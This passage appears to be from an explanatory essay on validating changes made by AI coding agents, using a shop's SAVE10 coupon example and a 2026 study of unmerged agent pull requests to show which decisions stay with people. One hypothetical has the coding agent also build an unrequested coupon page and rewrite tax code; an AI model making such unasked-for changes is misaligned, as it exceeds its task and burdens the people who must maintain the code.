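For the coupon change, the validator can give reviewers better evidence of intent than the coding agent's description by attaching the author's original request, their answers about shipping and the examples they confirmed. The shopkeeper can take responsibility for the prices the shop should charge but may be unable to explain the code, so the shop also needs someone who can maintain it.

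### Decisions that remain with a person

Some decisions remain even when the author and the validator agree on every price, such as the scope of the change. Suppose the coding agent also built a page for creating coupons and rewrote the tax calculation, and all of it works. The validator can list the changes that nobody requested, but the author has to decide whether the new page is worth maintaining and whether to accept a new tax calculation to get the coupon.

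Some changes involve a trade-off between designs that may each work as intended. To limit the discount code SAVE10 to one use per customer, the shop could require everyone to create an account, which would put some buyers off. It could check email addresses instead, but people with two addresses could then use the discount twice. A validator can test whether either design works, but not whether lost sales or extra discounts are worse for the shop.

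The author also has to decide whether to make the change. Suppose the shop normally makes 800 cents on an order with 8,000 cents of goods and charges exactly what shipping costs. SAVE10 takes 900 cents off that order, so the shop loses 100 cents on each one. If the discount applied only to the goods, the shop would break even. A validator with access to the shop's costs could flag the loss, but the author may be willing to lose money to attract new customers.

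Projects often turn down changes for reasons unrelated to whether they work. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 326 pull requests containing attempted fixes by AI agents, all closed without being merged. In 22.1% of cases, another pull request had already resolved the issue, and in 8.0% the issue was obsolete or a low priority. Together, these reasons account for nearly as many closures as failed tests and incorrect or incomplete fixes (33.4%).

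The sample comes from a dataset released in November 2025. Newer agents probably write fewer faulty fixes, but better coding wouldn't make a duplicate fix useful. A validator can detect some duplicates by searching for other pull requests on the same issue, and it makes sense to do this before building the sandbox. The project's maintainers decide whether an issue still matters enough to fix.
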